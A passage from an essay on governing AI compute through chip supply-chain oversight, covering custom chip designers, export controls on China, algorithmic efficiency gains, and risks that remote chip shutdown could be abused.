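Custom chips give regulators more designers to watch. A policy that relies on pressuring Nvidia would miss Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and cloud companies may become less cooperative as they start competing to sell chips. But these designers still rely largely on TSMC and the same three memory makers, so oversight of those suppliers would cover a new designer's chips from the first production wafer. That advantage could weaken if Intel or Samsung wins large accelerator orders, though inspectors could still manage visits to perhaps three groups of factories.

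Controls may also encourage rivals to build factories. Sastry and colleagues cite a 7-nanometer chip made in China for Huawei phones, which increased fears that US controls were speeding up Chinese production. Others reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before the controls of October 2022. The evidence can't settle this, because no one can observe what China would have done without the controls. In July, after Congress moved to put the three bills into the defense package, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing still opposed new measures. Counting chips gives other countries less reason to leave the supply chain than denying them chips does, unless they expect the count to lead to denial.

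Halting the factories would not stop chips already in use, and better algorithms will make those chips more useful. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year (a rate chosen only for illustration), then two years from now Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips could do what 5.6 million can do today. The draft treaty tries to cover installed chips through on-site verification and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Amazon's are easier to monitor than most, since they have one owner and sit in a limited number of large buildings. Chips that Amazon sells will be harder to monitor, which is a reason to settle the rules before late 2027.

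Some dangerous systems may need too few chips for these controls to catch them. A specialized biology model, for example, can be risky at a scale far below a useful reporting threshold. Lowering the threshold would bring in universities and small companies and intrude more on their privacy. Sastry and colleagues accept this limit and recommend exempting small-scale computing, which leaves such models to other kinds of regulation.

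The most serious objection to these controls is that they could be abused. A government could use them to cut off its critics as well as dangerous projects, hackers could take over a remote shutdown mechanism, and Amazon could use safety rules as a pretext to refuse chips to a competitor. Sastry and colleagues propose legal safeguards, regular reviews of what the controls cover, and a system in which several parties must approve the largest training runs. Shared approval would make it harder for one government or company to misuse its power, but any party with a veto could also block harmless work. Counting chips carries much less risk of abuse than being able to shut them down remotely, although a leak could still expose companies' plans. Governments could therefore start with confidential reports from TSMC and the memory makers, and demand much stronger evidence of danger before requiring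 remote control of chips.
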